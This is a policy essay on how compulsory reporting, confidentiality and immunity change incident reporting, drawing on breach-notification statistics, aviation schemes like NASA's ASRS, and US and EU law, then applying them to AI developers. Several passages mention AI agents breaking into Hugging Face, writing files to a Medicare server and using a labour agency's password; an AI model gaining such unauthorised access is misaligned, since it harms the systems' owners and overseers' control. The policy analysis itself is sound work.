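Breach-notification laws give the longest record of what companies do when reporting becomes compulsory. California's law, the first in any US state, took effect in 2003. In 2018, Australia, the UK and Canada all moved from largely voluntary to compulsory reporting within nine months. Their regulators had been counting the voluntary reports, so the numbers before and after the change can be compared.

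### The counts before and after

In the UK, breach notification became compulsory for almost any organisation that handles personal data when the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018. Earlier EU law had required only the telecoms sector to report breaches. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, received 3,311 breach reports in 2017–18 and 13,840 under the GDPR the following year, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *ICO Publishes First Annual Report Since GDPR's Implementation*. This fourfold rise probably understates the change, because the GDPR applied for only about ten months of the second year, and the monthly rate rose nearly fivefold.

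Australia's Notifiable Data Breaches scheme began on 22 February 2018. It requires government agencies and businesses covered by the Privacy Act to report breaches that are likely to cause serious harm. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the privacy regulator, received 114 voluntary notifications in the financial year 2016–17, according to its *Notifiable Data Breaches Scheme 12-month Insights Report* (2019). In 2018–19 the OAIC received 1,160 notifications, of which 950 were compulsory.

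The OAIC's headline figure is a 712% increase in notifications, from 159 in the year before April 2018 to 1,132 in the year after. The correct increase is 612%, because 1,132 is 7.12 times 159. The baseline of 159 also counts only voluntary notifications. It leaves out another 63 made under the compulsory scheme, which was already in force for the last five weeks of that year.

Canada's rule took effect on 1 November 2018 and covers breaches that pose "a real risk of significant harm" to individuals. Nearly a year later, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2019) had received 680 reports, six times as many as in the same period a year earlier. It had expected a smaller increase, based on what happened when the province of Alberta made reporting compulsory.

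| Country and start date | What the regulator counted | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 25 May 2018 | Reports of personal data breaches | 3,311 in 2017–18 | 13,840 under the GDPR in the next reporting year | About 4 times |
| Australia, 22 February 2018 | Notifications, compulsory and voluntary | 114 in 2016–17 | 1,160 in 2018–19 | About 10 times |
| Canada, 1 November 2018 | Reports from businesses | About 113 (one sixth of 680) | 680 in nearly a year | 6 times |

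The increase in Australia was also sudden. Voluntary notifications rose from 107 in 2015–16 to 114 the next year. In the first full quarter of the compulsory scheme, the OAIC received 242 notifications, followed by 245, 262 and 215 in the next three quarters. A growing number of breaches would probably have caused a more gradual increase that continued after the first quarter.

Since then, annual totals have grown faster in some places than in others. Australia had 1,205 notifications in 2025, 8% more than in 2024 and the most in any year of the scheme (OAIC's *Data breach notifications increase to all time high in 2025* (2026)). Canadian companies made 681 reports in the fiscal year covered by the privacy commissioner's 2023 annual report, one more than in the first year of compulsory reporting (Tech Newsday's *Data breach reports up, led by financial sector* (2023)).

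The most recent figure for the EU comes from the law firm DLA Piper (2026), which surveyed data protection regulators across Europe. It found an average of 443 notifications a day in the year to late January 2026, or roughly 162,000 in all, up from 363 a day the year before.

### Counts and rates

Suppose reports to a regulator rise from 100 to 900 a year after reporting becomes compulsory. If there were 3,000 incidents each year, the reporting rate rose from about 3% to 30%. If incidents doubled to 6,000 in the second year, it rose to only 15%. The regulator receives 900 reports in both cases, so it can't tell from the count alone how much the reporting rate rose.

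| Incidents before | Incidents after | Reports after that describe real incidents | Reporting rate before | Reporting rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 900 | 3% | 30% |
| 3,000 | 6,000 | 900 | 3% | 15% |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 600, because 300 of the 900 did not meet the definition | 3% | 20% |
| 3,000 | 27,000 | 900 | 3% | 3% |

The last row shows how much incidents would have had to rise to explain the whole increase in reports. A rise that large is very unlikely for the 2018 jumps. In Australia, breaches would have had to become about ten times as common in two years, with most of the growth in the weeks after the law took effect. The reporting rate almost certainly rose in all three countries, though the counts don't show what it rose to.

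Smaller changes are much harder to interpret. The 22% increase that DLA Piper found could mean more breaches, more willingness to report them, or both. According to Digital Watch's *GDPR violation reports surge across Europe in 2025, study finds* (2026), the firm mentioned expanding digital systems, geopolitical cyber risks and new reporting laws as possible causes. The first two would increase the number of incidents, while new laws would increase the share that companies report.

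Reports can also fall for reasons unrelated to the number of attacks. In one half-year, notifications to the OAIC fell by 16%, partly because some victims of ransomware (software that locks a company's files until it pays) decided they didn't have to report. They cited a "lack of evidence" that the attackers had viewed or copied any data, according to *Australia has a cybercrime under-reporting problem*. A company that keeps poor logs will find it easier to reach that conclusion.

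Comparisons between countries mislead for a similar reason. In the first eight months of the GDPR, the Netherlands had about 15,400 notifications and Germany about 12,600, despite having nearly five times as many people. Dutch organisations are unlikely to have been that much worse at protecting data. The IAPP (2019), an association of privacy professionals, suggests that Dutch organisations were used to reporting, because a similar duty had applied since January 2016, and that many international companies have their headquarters in the Netherlands.

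Organisations in the Netherlands reported 20,881 breaches in 2018, about 15,000 of them after the GDPR took effect on 25 May. The daily rate rose from roughly 41 to 68, even though reporting was compulsory throughout. Publicity about the GDPR and its much larger fines probably explain part of the increase. Some of the rise in other countries may have had the same causes, and the OAIC attributes part of the Australian rise to its awareness campaigns and media coverage.

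#### Which incidents belong in the total?

*Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip* (Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten, 2017) divides breaches into four layers, from top to bottom: those that are public, those a company notified someone about but that never became public, those it detected but kept to itself, and those it never detected.

Companies can report only the breaches they know about. If companies in the example detected only 1,200 of the 3,000 incidents, 900 reports would be 30% of all incidents but 75% of the detected ones. Even if they reported every incident they detected, only 40% of all incidents would be reported. A regulator can use the 30% figure to see how much harm it is missing and the 75% figure to see how well companies are obeying the law.

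### Estimating the number of hidden incidents

Confidential surveys can find incidents that companies didn't report. Statistics Netherlands surveys about 20,000 randomly selected companies each year and has asked about ransomware since 2021. *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) reproduces its results for 2021 and 2022. About 48% of large companies that suffered an attack said they had told the police, compared with 43% of medium-sized companies and 25% of small ones.

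Surveys also have weaknesses. One employee usually answers for the whole company and may not know what happened. Only about half of the companies invited to a comparable survey in England and Wales took part. Companies may play down attacks even when the survey is confidential, and they cannot report attacks they never noticed.

Many ransomware groups run leak sites, where they publish the names or data of victims who refuse to pay. Researchers can use these sites to check how many of those victims had gone to the police. Meurs and colleagues combined leak-site entries with police reports and the records of the leading Dutch incident response firm, and found 477 separate attacks between 2019 and 2022, 30 of which appeared only on leak sites. Victims on these sites aren't typical, however, because companies that pay usually stay off them and the gangs prefer to publicise well-known names.

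#### Capture-recapture

Biologists developed capture-recapture to count animals they couldn't see all at once. They catch, mark and release some fish, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same arithmetic can estimate the total number of incidents from the overlap between two lists.

Suppose a regulator has reports of 100 incidents and a separate source has found 40, of which 8 are also on the regulator's list. The regulator therefore knows about 8 out of 40, or 20%, of the incidents that the other source found. If those 40 are a fair sample of all incidents, the regulator's 100 reports are also 20% of the total, which must be about 500:

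total = (100 × 40) / 8 = 500

The two lists contain 132 different incidents between them, so about 368 are on neither.

The estimate depends heavily on the overlap, which is often small. If chance had produced five shared incidents instead of eight, the estimate would be 800, and with eleven it would be about 364.

The bigger problem is that the calculation assumes the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list makes an incident no more or less likely to be on the other. Real lists rarely are. If highly visible incidents tend to reach both lists and less visible ones reach neither, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. Suppose there were 1,000 incidents. Independent lists of 100 and 40 would share about four, but this tendency could raise the overlap to eight, and the researcher would then estimate 500 incidents.

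Being on one list can also make an incident less likely to appear on another. A company that hires a response firm may do so to deal with an attack without involving the police. If this reduced the overlap from eight to two, the estimate would rise to 2,000. Poor matching has the same effect, because an incident described differently on each list is counted as two.

A third list lets researchers test whether pairs of lists are related and adjust for it. Meurs and colleagues did this and also separated companies by size. They estimated that ransomware hit 138 large Dutch companies and 219 medium-sized ones over the four years. The police had reports of 48 of the attacks on large companies (about 35%) and 75 of those on medium-sized ones (about 34%). The paper's abstract gives the shares reported to the police as 41% and 40%, but those figures also include attacks known only from the response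 firm or a leak site.

For large companies, the 95% confidence interval for the total number of attacks runs from about 112 to 180, so the police could have heard about anywhere from 27% to 43% of them.

The choice of model matters at least as much. The simple formula, applied only to the police and leak-site lists for large companies, gives about 91 attacks (48 × 19 / 10). Adding one term to the preferred model, so that a leak-site appearance and a police report can affect each other, raises the estimated total for large companies from 138 to 226, and for small companies from about 2,700 to about 12,300. Meurs and colleagues treat the figure for small companies as unreliable.

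Bellert, Günster and Kozbur (2026) think capture-recapture is biased whenever the recorded cases are unrepresentative. Their preliminary working paper, *Estimating Dark Figures of Crime*, treats each police record as the result of two events: an incident happening and someone recording it. They estimate the probability of each separately by looking for factors that affect only one. Using police data from two Swiss cantons, they estimate that more than 99% of cyber incidents at companies go unrecorded.

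That is far from the Dutch result. Part of the difference must come from what each study counts, since a successful ransomware attack is hard to ignore, while a company may not report lesser incidents to the police. The Swiss estimate also implies that between 10% and 18% of companies in the canton of St Gallen suffer an incident every month, so it must include many minor ones. Together, the two results give little support for any general statement about the share of cyber incidents that companies report.

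### What the laws changed besides the number of reports

#### Identity theft

People who know that a thief has their data can cancel a card or watch their bank statements. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) ran the best-known test of whether notifying people reduces identity theft, using complaints to the FTC to compare US states as they adopted breach-notification laws. According to Bisogni and colleagues, the study found that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by an average of 6.1%. The true effect could be larger, because people who receive a notice are also more likely to discover a theft and complain about it.

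Bisogni and colleagues doubt that the notices themselves help people much, because they arrive so late. Their evidence concerns timing, so it doesn't directly contradict the 6.1% figure. The laws could also reduce identity theft by encouraging companies to protect data better. Studies of that incentive have produced mixed results. One found that US hospitals lost patients over the three years after a breach, while another found that sales at breached companies rose.

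#### Delay

In the study by Bisogni and colleagues, companies notified people an average of 44 days after discovering a breach and 102 days after the breach itself. The figures come from 430 letters published by attorneys general in four US states in 2014. The time from breach to notice was 71% longer for hacking than for accidental disclosures.

By that standard, OpenAI's delay in the Medicare case was not unusual. It notified Services Australia 29 days after documenting the breach and 83 days after it happened. But the American companies often had to identify and write to thousands of customers, whereas OpenAI had to contact one government agency.

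Companies haven't become quicker to report breaches as they have gained experience with the laws. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis*, researchers who analysed thousands of US notifications found that the time between an attack and its report lengthened significantly after 2017. Some of the increase could be because attackers stay hidden for longer, which no reporting deadline can prevent. But the GDPR's 72-hour limit starts only once an organisation knows about the breach, and the ICO still found after the first year that many organisations had trouble meeting it, according to Ropes & Gray's *GDPR One Year On* (2019).

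#### Publication, exemptions and fines

Because US state laws differ, researchers can compare individual rules. Bisogni and colleagues analysed 1,502 publicly known breaches from 2014 and 2015, adjusting for the number of companies in each sector and state.

- States where the attorney general published companies' notification letters had 43% more publicly known breaches.
- States that required companies to inform the attorney general, who then kept the letters private, had no detectable increase.
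- A duty to inform credit reporting agencies went with 34% more.
- An exemption for breaches that the company itself judged unlikely to cause harm went with 21% fewer.
- Caps on fines, and a right for customers to sue over a missing notice, made no detectable difference.

The 43% mostly shows that publishing letters makes breaches public, so it isn't evidence that companies became more honest. It does show how much stays hidden when a regulator receives reports but doesn't publish them. In 2015, 781 breaches became public. Bisogni and colleagues estimate that 1,264 would have done so if every state had published the letters, required notice to credit agencies and abolished the low-risk exemption.

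These estimates assume that companies in the same sector suffer breaches equally often in every state. They also assign each breach to the state where the company has its headquarters, which may not be where the customers live. The results changed little when the researchers left out the sectors with the most multi-state companies.

The result on fines is weaker than it looks because all of the state laws allowed penalties for failing to notify, so the study could test only whether capping them mattered. A company that expects nobody to find out has little reason to care about the maximum fine, which fits the cost model of silence set out earlier. European totals don't settle whether fines affect reporting either. DLA Piper found that GDPR fines came to about €1.2 billion in 2025, close to the previous year's total, while notifications rose by 22%, but many of those fines had nothing to do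 with late or missing notifications.

The ICO seldom punished organisations that did report. It received about 14,000 reports in the first year of the GDPR and closed more than 12,000 of them, according to Ropes & Gray. Around 17.5% of the closed cases required the organisation to take action, and fewer than 0.5% led to an improvement plan or a fine.

#### Over-reporting and notice fatigue

Compulsory reporting also brings in reports of events that the law doesn't cover. Hunton Andrews Kurth considers it "clear" that UK organisations reported too much in the first year. In Guernsey, a small British island territory with its own data protection law, the regulator received 49 reports between April and June 2026, of which ten fell below the reporting threshold and four were high-risk (ODPA's *Total breaches down in second quarter of 2026* (2026)).

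The regulator in Guernsey welcomed the unnecessary reports as a sign that organisations took the law seriously, and it can easily read 49 of them. A regulator that receives tens of thousands may miss an urgent one. Canada deals with this by requiring companies to report only breaches that pose a real risk of significant harm, but to keep a record of every breach for at least two years. The privacy commissioner can inspect those records without waiting for a report, and so can check whether companies are setting the threshold too high. The commissioner had carried out a first round of inspections within a year.

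Notice fatigue is the equivalent problem for the public. Someone who has received a dozen letters about breaches may throw away the next one, even if it is about their bank account. Counts of notifications don't measure how people respond to them. People also often learn of a breach before the company tells them. In a survey cited by Bisogni and colleagues, 44% of people who learned of a breach first heard about it from another source, such as the news or their bank.

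### What carries over to AI agents

The 2018 figures are good evidence that voluntary reporting misses most of what companies would report if they had to. There is no obvious reason to expect AI developers to be different. In 2026 they had few clear duties to report, and outsiders had to expose several of their incidents.

But requiring AI developers to report incidents probably wouldn't increase reporting as much as breach laws did. Those laws apply to a huge number of organisations, and many of the new reports came from small businesses or concerned minor mistakes. Canada's commissioner saw a significant rise in breaches affecting very few people, often just one. Some of those companies had probably never thought about reporting before the law and its publicity. Only a few developers build the most capable models, and their lawyers follow the rules closely, so raising awareness would achieve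 little.

Because there are so few major developers, a regulator could also inspect a sample of runs from each, though it couldn't read the logs of every shop and clinic. The sample would give a better estimate of hidden incidents than capture-recapture, which relies on the overlap between two lists of reports. Developers and victims would both tend to report the conspicuous incidents, which would make the capture-recapture estimate too low. Victims often can't tell whose agent it was, so matching the two lists would be difficult, and this would push the estimate up by an unknown amount.

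The usual trigger for breach notification works poorly for incidents involving agents. The laws in all three countries concern personal data, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face or wrote files to the Medicare server apparently took none. A test based on likely harm to individuals would therefore miss most of the known cases. Even a broader test of harm would be hard to apply, because the developer would have to judge the effects on someone else's computer system. Some of the ransomware victims in Australia decided that they lacked the evidence to report, even though they could examine their own machines. A rule based on unauthorised access alone would leave developers less room to reach that conclusion.

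Compulsory reporting also does little about incidents that nobody has detected. Developers should be able to detect incidents more easily than most breach victims can, because they hold records of what their agents did. But they still have to check those records, and a reporting deadline that starts on discovery gives them no reason to check sooner.

The most important difference is that an AI developer would be reporting a break-in by its own agent, while a retailer that tells the ICO about a break-in is usually reporting a crime against itself. The retailer may have been careless with its customers' data, but somebody else stole it, and the ICO's record suggests that a fine is unlikely. The developer therefore has more to lose from each report than most of the companies behind the 2018 figures, so a legal duty alone may lead it to report a smaller share of the incidents it knows about.

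## Do confidentiality and immunity bring in more reports?

A regulator can make reporting less risky by protecting the people and companies that report. Schemes described as "confidential" or "non-punitive" offer some mix of four protections, each of which removes a different reason not to report.

One way to protect reporters is to hide their names. This helps an employee who fears their manager, or a pilot who fears the regulator, but others can still learn that the event happened.

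Another is to keep the report from the public, usually by exempting it from freedom-of-information requests. The regulator knows who reported, but journalists, customers and competitors don't, so the reporter has less reason to fear bad publicity or the loss of trade secrets.

A legal bar on using the report as evidence helps reporters who worry that it would help the other side prove its case. In the labour agency example, the agency could still sue the developer over the agent's login, but it would have to prove its claim with other evidence, such as server records.

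A waiver of penalties goes further. It removes the fine or licence suspension, and can do so even when the regulator heard about the event from someone else. In the earlier model of why companies stay silent, a waiver reduces what a reporting company loses from the incident itself, while the other protections reduce only the additional losses from reporting it.

### Why American pilots wouldn't report to their regulator

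Aviation has the longest experience with these protections. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no way to share the warning with other airlines, according to the FAA's *ASRS*, a paper in which NASA argues for confidential reporting.

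Hardly anyone used the reporting programme that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, opened in April 1975. Linda Connell, who later ran NASA's system, says that the FAA's programme had received no reports after six months (*Safety through confidentiality*, an interview by AOPA, a pilots' association). Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, writes that reports rose about tenfold once NASA took over, which implies that the FAA had received at least a few by then.

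Pilots had good reasons not to report to the FAA, which wrote aviation rules and punished those who broke them. It had also run an earlier scheme, from 1968 to 1971, that collected reports of near collisions under a promise of immunity. Participants came to believe that the FAA had manipulated or left out their data. The FAA withdrew the immunity after about a year, reports fell sharply, and it abandoned the scheme because it received too few reports to be useful.

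The main pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not receive the reports itself, and suggested NASA. NASA had no power to punish anyone, and its researchers in California were already studying human error in aviation. The two agencies agreed that the FAA would pay for a new system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and NASA would run it. It began operating on 15 April 1976.

The FAA had apparently offered to waive discipline in 1975 too, which suggests that much of the increase in reports came from changing who received them. But Connell says that an FAA official also insisted on very strong immunity incentives while the new system was being set up, so NASA's independence can't explain the whole increase.

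### How the NASA system works

Suppose a pilot climbs above an assigned altitude. The pilot fills in a form describing what happened and why, with their name and contact details on a separate identification strip. NASA first checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. It sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, with a copy to the FAA. The reporter's name stays on those reports.

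For all other reports, an analyst can telephone the pilot if something is unclear. In 1979 about 16% of reports needed a call, and analysts reached about 70% of those reporters. NASA then stamps the strip with the time, returns it to the pilot and keeps no copy. Staff also delete details in the text that could identify anyone involved. In the public database, even the airport's name may be replaced with "ZZZ". After that, NASA has little to hand over if somebody demands the reporter's name.

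The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the legal protections. The FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, to take action against a pilot, except where it concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns about the violation in some other way, it can investigate and record a finding, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

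- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
- the pilot proves that a report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip is proof that the pilot filed a report, so the pilot has to give up anonymity only if the FAA has already built a case from other evidence.

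#### The fight over immunity

The original waiver was much broader. If anybody reported an incident on time, the FAA generally could not discipline anyone involved in it. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the waiver, arguing that "freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another". According to Bond's figures, the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and the waiver had blocked another 116. Bond said that at least one airline had handed its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation.

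The system's defenders replied that only about 3% of reports concerned matters the FAA wanted to enforce. They also found that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time whether a report existed. The two sides settled on a waiver that covered only the person who filed the report, and only if the FAA had not found that person in violation since the programme began. Today's rules relax that condition with a five-year limit.

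The system kept growing after the waiver was narrowed. *NASA aviation safety reporting system* counts 1,464 reports in the system's first quarter of operation. By 1979 NASA was receiving more than 5,000 a year, although the designers had expected 2,000, and in 2023 it received 106,087. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) puts the total at over 2.3 million and says that the system now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, although it received only 8,846 in February 2026.

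These figures don't show how much of the growth came from the protections. Air traffic has grown a lot since 1976, and filing online is easier than posting a form. Eisenbraun also foresaw that the narrower waiver could produce several reports of the same incident, because each person involved now had to file one to gain protection. The number of reports could then hold steady even if people reported fewer incidents.

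Connell says that about 42% of reports involve no broken rule. Their senders had no penalty to escape, so they must have had other motives, such as getting a hazard fixed. One pilot told NASA that controllers near Las Vegas had directed a flight at 3,500 feet through an area where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. It was the second such report, and NASA alerted the FAA, which changed the procedure.

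NASA warns in the paper on the FAA's website that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what happens in the air. Its system has identified many hazards, but it can't measure what share of incidents pilots report.

### Denmark's law and a Dutch prosecution

In Denmark, air traffic controllers often kept quiet when two aircraft came too close, because they could face punishment and journalists could obtain their reports. In 2000 the head of the controllers' association explained this on prime-time television, and a parliamentary committee took up the matter. Parliament passed a law the next year.

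Danish law made reporting compulsory, and people who don't report can be fined. A controller or pilot who reports within 72 hours is immune from prosecution and discipline, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and revealing a reporter's name is an offence. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains that when a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller keeps the protection only by reporting the same event. Someone who expects the other side to report therefore has a strong reason to report too.

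The best-known result comes from Naviair, Denmark's air traffic control provider. It received 980 reports in the first year under the law, up from 15 the year before, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by the international aviation group GAIN. On a like-for-like basis, reporting roughly tripled. The 15 earlier reports all seem to have concerned aircraft that came too close together, as did 40 to 50 of the 980. Most of the others covered events that controllers had not previously reported, including minor deviations and technical faults.

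Pilots' reports rose less, by just over 75%, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper that Denmark presented to ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency.

Near collisions probably didn't triple in a year, so controllers must have reported a larger share of them. The reason is less clear, because Denmark introduced the duty, the confidentiality and the immunity together. Naviair also briefed its controllers extensively, set up a department with six investigators and let staff report by computer. Any of these could have raised the figures, and nobody tested them separately. A change of definition can also raise the number of reports. At skeyes, the Belgian air traffic control provider, reports rose by 62% between 2015 and 2016, partly because a new EU regulation had widened the list of reportable events.

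Evidence from the Netherlands runs in the opposite direction and is easier to interpret. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned its take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when its pilots saw another aircraft being towed across the runway. Prosecutors charged three controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Moxon wrote in the trade magazine *Flight International* that reports from controllers nevertheless fell by 50%. Neither Moxon nor the Dutch air traffic control provider, LVNL (2024), mentions a change in reporting requirements that could explain the fall. However, LVNL wanted legal protection for its staff, so it had an interest in stressing the damage.

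Reports to the earlier American scheme for near collisions also dropped off after its immunity ended. Together with the Danish increase, these cases are fairly good evidence that fear of punishment suppresses reports. They don't show that a complete amnesty is necessary. Dutch prosecutors can still act where there was intent or gross negligence, and LVNL tells them directly about serious events. LVNL says that reporting has since recovered and that there has been no prosecution in commercial aviation for more than ten years.

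### American hospitals

Legal protection has produced weaker results in American medicine. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can voluntarily report errors to outside bodies called patient safety organizations. The act protects what hospitals prepare for these organizations, including analyses of why an error occurred, from use in most lawsuits.

Hospitals that take part in the programme generally like it. HHS OIG, the inspector general of the US health department, found in 2019 that over half of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organization. Of those, 80% said the organization's feedback had helped prevent later harm. Most hospitals outside the programme thought it duplicated other safety work.

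The act was also meant to help hospitals across the country learn from one another, but the results have been poor. Its national database produced its first public figures in 2019, fourteen years after the act. They drew on 1.1 million records, but only about 15% of the listed organizations had supplied any (AHRQ's *NPSD Dashboards*, 2019). In 2025 HHS OIG concluded that the programme "has fallen short" in improving safety nationally. Organizations define harm differently, which makes their records hard to combine, and hospitals remain unsure what the law protects. The agency in charge accepted all four recommendations in HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program*, but none of them called for clarifying the legal protection for hospitals' own reports. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, suggested clarifying that protection as one way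 to break the "logjam" in the data.

So the act brought in many reports, but most of what hospitals learned did not reach a place where others could use it. NASA had the advantage of being a single recipient that publishes its own findings. Its promise is also easier to understand, because a pilot can check four conditions and keep the returned strip, while a hospital has to predict how a court will classify each document.

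### Protections in cyber law

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in 2015 to protect companies from lawsuits for sharing technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious server. That would help a victim like Hugging Face warn others. It would do little for a developer whose own agent was the intruder, because the protection doesn't extend to liability for the attack itself. Congress also gave the act an expiry date and let it lapse in October 2025 before reviving it for a short period, which gives companies less reason to rely on its protection.

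CIRCIA, the 2022 law on reporting attacks on critical infrastructure, has stronger protections for the reports it will require. The reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Claimants can't use a report in court, or drafts a company wrote solely to prepare it, and regulators can't base a penalty on information they obtained only from the report. These protections don't cover records the company would have kept anyway. If a company fails to report and the federal cybersecurity agency has to subpoena the information, the agency can pass it to prosecutors and regulators. Companies therefore have a reason to report before they receive a subpoena.

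### What AI law offers

California's SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts reports of critical safety incidents from the California Public Records Act. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, combined information about them every year from 2027. The office and the attorney general can pass individual reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The reporting section does not bar the attorney general from using a report against the developer that filed it, nor does it promise that developer a lower fine.

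The confidentiality rules also keep information from people who could use it. LawAI points out that California can't share a report with other developers exposed to the same failure. It recommends letting the state send those developers confidential alerts and publish urgent findings in anonymised form. NASA has done much the same since 1976, and issued 130 alerts in the first three months.

In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to respect the confidentiality of information they receive, including trade secrets. Under the Code of Practice, reporting a serious incident, such as a break-in, is not an admission of wrongdoing. The AI Office can still investigate what the report describes and seek a fine.

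| Scheme | Hides the reporter's name | Keeps the report from the public | Limits its use as evidence | Waives penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's ASRS | Yes, except for crimes and accidents | Publishes selected reports without names | Yes, in FAA enforcement | Yes, on four conditions |
| Denmark's 2001 law | Yes, outside the body handling the report | Yes, apart from summaries | Yes, with exceptions such as gross negligence | Yes, with the same exceptions |
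| US Patient Safety Act | Generally | Yes | Yes, though hospitals are unsure how far | No |
| CIRCIA | When the agency shares information more widely | Yes | Yes | No |
| California SB 53 | Only in the annual summary | Yes | No | No |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Not from the AI Office | Generally | No, but a report is no admission | No |

The AI laws are weakest in the last two columns, and a developer's lawyers are likely to worry most about lawsuits and fines.

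### A safe harbour at the AI Office

A safe harbour protects those who report incidents from some or all of the penalties for what they report. LawAI suggests one for the EU, modelled on aviation, to learn about incidents that the AI Act may not oblige developers to report, such as those involving only internal models. In the full version, developers that report would escape sanctions. LawAI also describes a softer version that the AI Office could adopt through guidance. The office would treat a developer that reported all its incidents as acting in good faith, and would respond mainly with monitoring rather than fines. The Commission has already promised "increased trust" to companies that follow the Code of Practice.

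It is unclear whether the Act covers unreleased models, so a developer that reports an incident with one risks giving the AI Office material for a case about whether the Act applies. The proposed promise not to seek fines would reduce that risk.

But the AI Office can waive only its own penalties. It can't stop an affected organisation from suing, or a data protection authority or an American attorney general from taking enforcement action. The Act also allows EU regulators to share confidential information with foreign counterparts. LawAI considers this a benefit, since American authorities would learn about more incidents. But a developer under investigation in California could respond by putting less in its report to the AI Office. The EU could reduce this risk by sharing reports only with authorities that agree not to use them for enforcement, though some might refuse.

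The softer version also depends on knowing whether a developer has reported "all" its incidents. The AI Office would need to inspect some of the developer's records to find out. Otherwise a company could report only its conspicuous incidents and receive the same goodwill as a competitor that reported every one.

Bond worries that immunity could weaken accountability. Fines give developers a reason to contain their agents, and a company that can escape them by filing a report may take less care. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* observes that learning and accountability often call for opposite designs, and that few systems manage both. It suggests a separate system for each. Aviation roughly does this, with NASA collecting reports and the FAA enforcing the rules. The AI Office would do both jobs, an arrangement American pilots distrusted in 1975.

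### Would secrecy hurt the victims?

Keeping reports secret could protect a company but disadvantage the people it harmed. If the developer in the labour agency example filed a confidential report, the agency might never learn whose agent had used its password. If it did find out, it might be unable to use the most useful account of what went wrong. The current cases against OpenAI draw heavily on what the company and its evaluators published, and a broad secrecy rule could have kept some of that out of court.

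A narrower rule would protect the report and the analysis in it, but not the underlying facts. The developer would give the regulator a frank explanation of why its agent went looking for passwords, which safeguard failed and what the engineers now think they should have done. The regulator couldn't use that document in court. It could still demand the agent's activity logs, the instructions staff gave it and the emails they wrote at the time, because those exist whether or not anybody files a report. CIRCIA draws the line here. The Patient Safety Act is similar in that hospitals can't use it to protect information they collect for compulsory outside reports, as American Data Network's *What Hospitals Might Miss About Patient Safety Organization Privilege Protections* explains.

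The developer would also have to send the agency a separate notice, which would have no protection. The notice would include when the agent got in, which systems and files it reached, and which credentials it used, so that the agency could secure its website and decide whether to sue.

The separate notice matters more for AI agents than for hospitals. A patient usually knows which hospital to ask for records, but the labour agency doesn't know which developer to ask. Getting the raw records may not help the agency much either. OpenAI's review of past runs covers roughly 50 petabytes, and an agency that received even a small part of that would struggle to find the few lines about its own server. If the only readable summary is in the protected report, the agency can't in practice learn the facts, even though the facts themselves aren't protected.

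Companies would also have a reason to claim protection for as many records as possible, as they already do with legal privilege. An engineer's first explanation of a failure contains both facts and analysis, and a lawyer could argue that it is protected because it was written for the regulator. Hospitals are still unsure which records are protected two decades after the Patient Safety Act. A rule for AI could avoid some of these disputes by listing records that are never protected, starting with activity logs and the agent's chain of thought, and by requiring developers to preserve them.

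These protections don't remove the developer's fear of being sued by the victim, nor should they, because the victim may have a fair claim. A safe harbour built on these lines would stop a developer's report from being used against it and perhaps spare it a fine, but the developer would still have to pay for the damage.

### Pilots and large companies

The aviation protections mostly serve individuals who make honest mistakes. A pilot who misheard an altitude gained nothing by it, and a fine will not do much to prevent the next slip. The psychologist James Reason wrote in a foreword to the GAIN guide that only around 10% of actions in aviation mishaps are blameworthy. An AI developer's incident may instead follow from a decision to save money or release a model sooner. Penalties can change such decisions, so waiving them gives up more deterrence than it does in aviation.

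The NASA rules would also suit a developer badly if a regulator copied them unchanged. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department with the name attached, and an agent's break-in might be a crime. The condition about earlier violations would soon exclude a company with dozens of incidents. A developer couldn't rely on anonymity either. A pilot is hard to identify among more than 100,000 reports a year, but only a few companies build the most capable models, so a description of the model or the test could be enough to identify one. In the 1970s, aviation groups agreed to support NASA's system only after it removed airlines' names and aircraft models from its data. Removing the equivalent details from a report about an AI agent would take out much of what other developers need to know.

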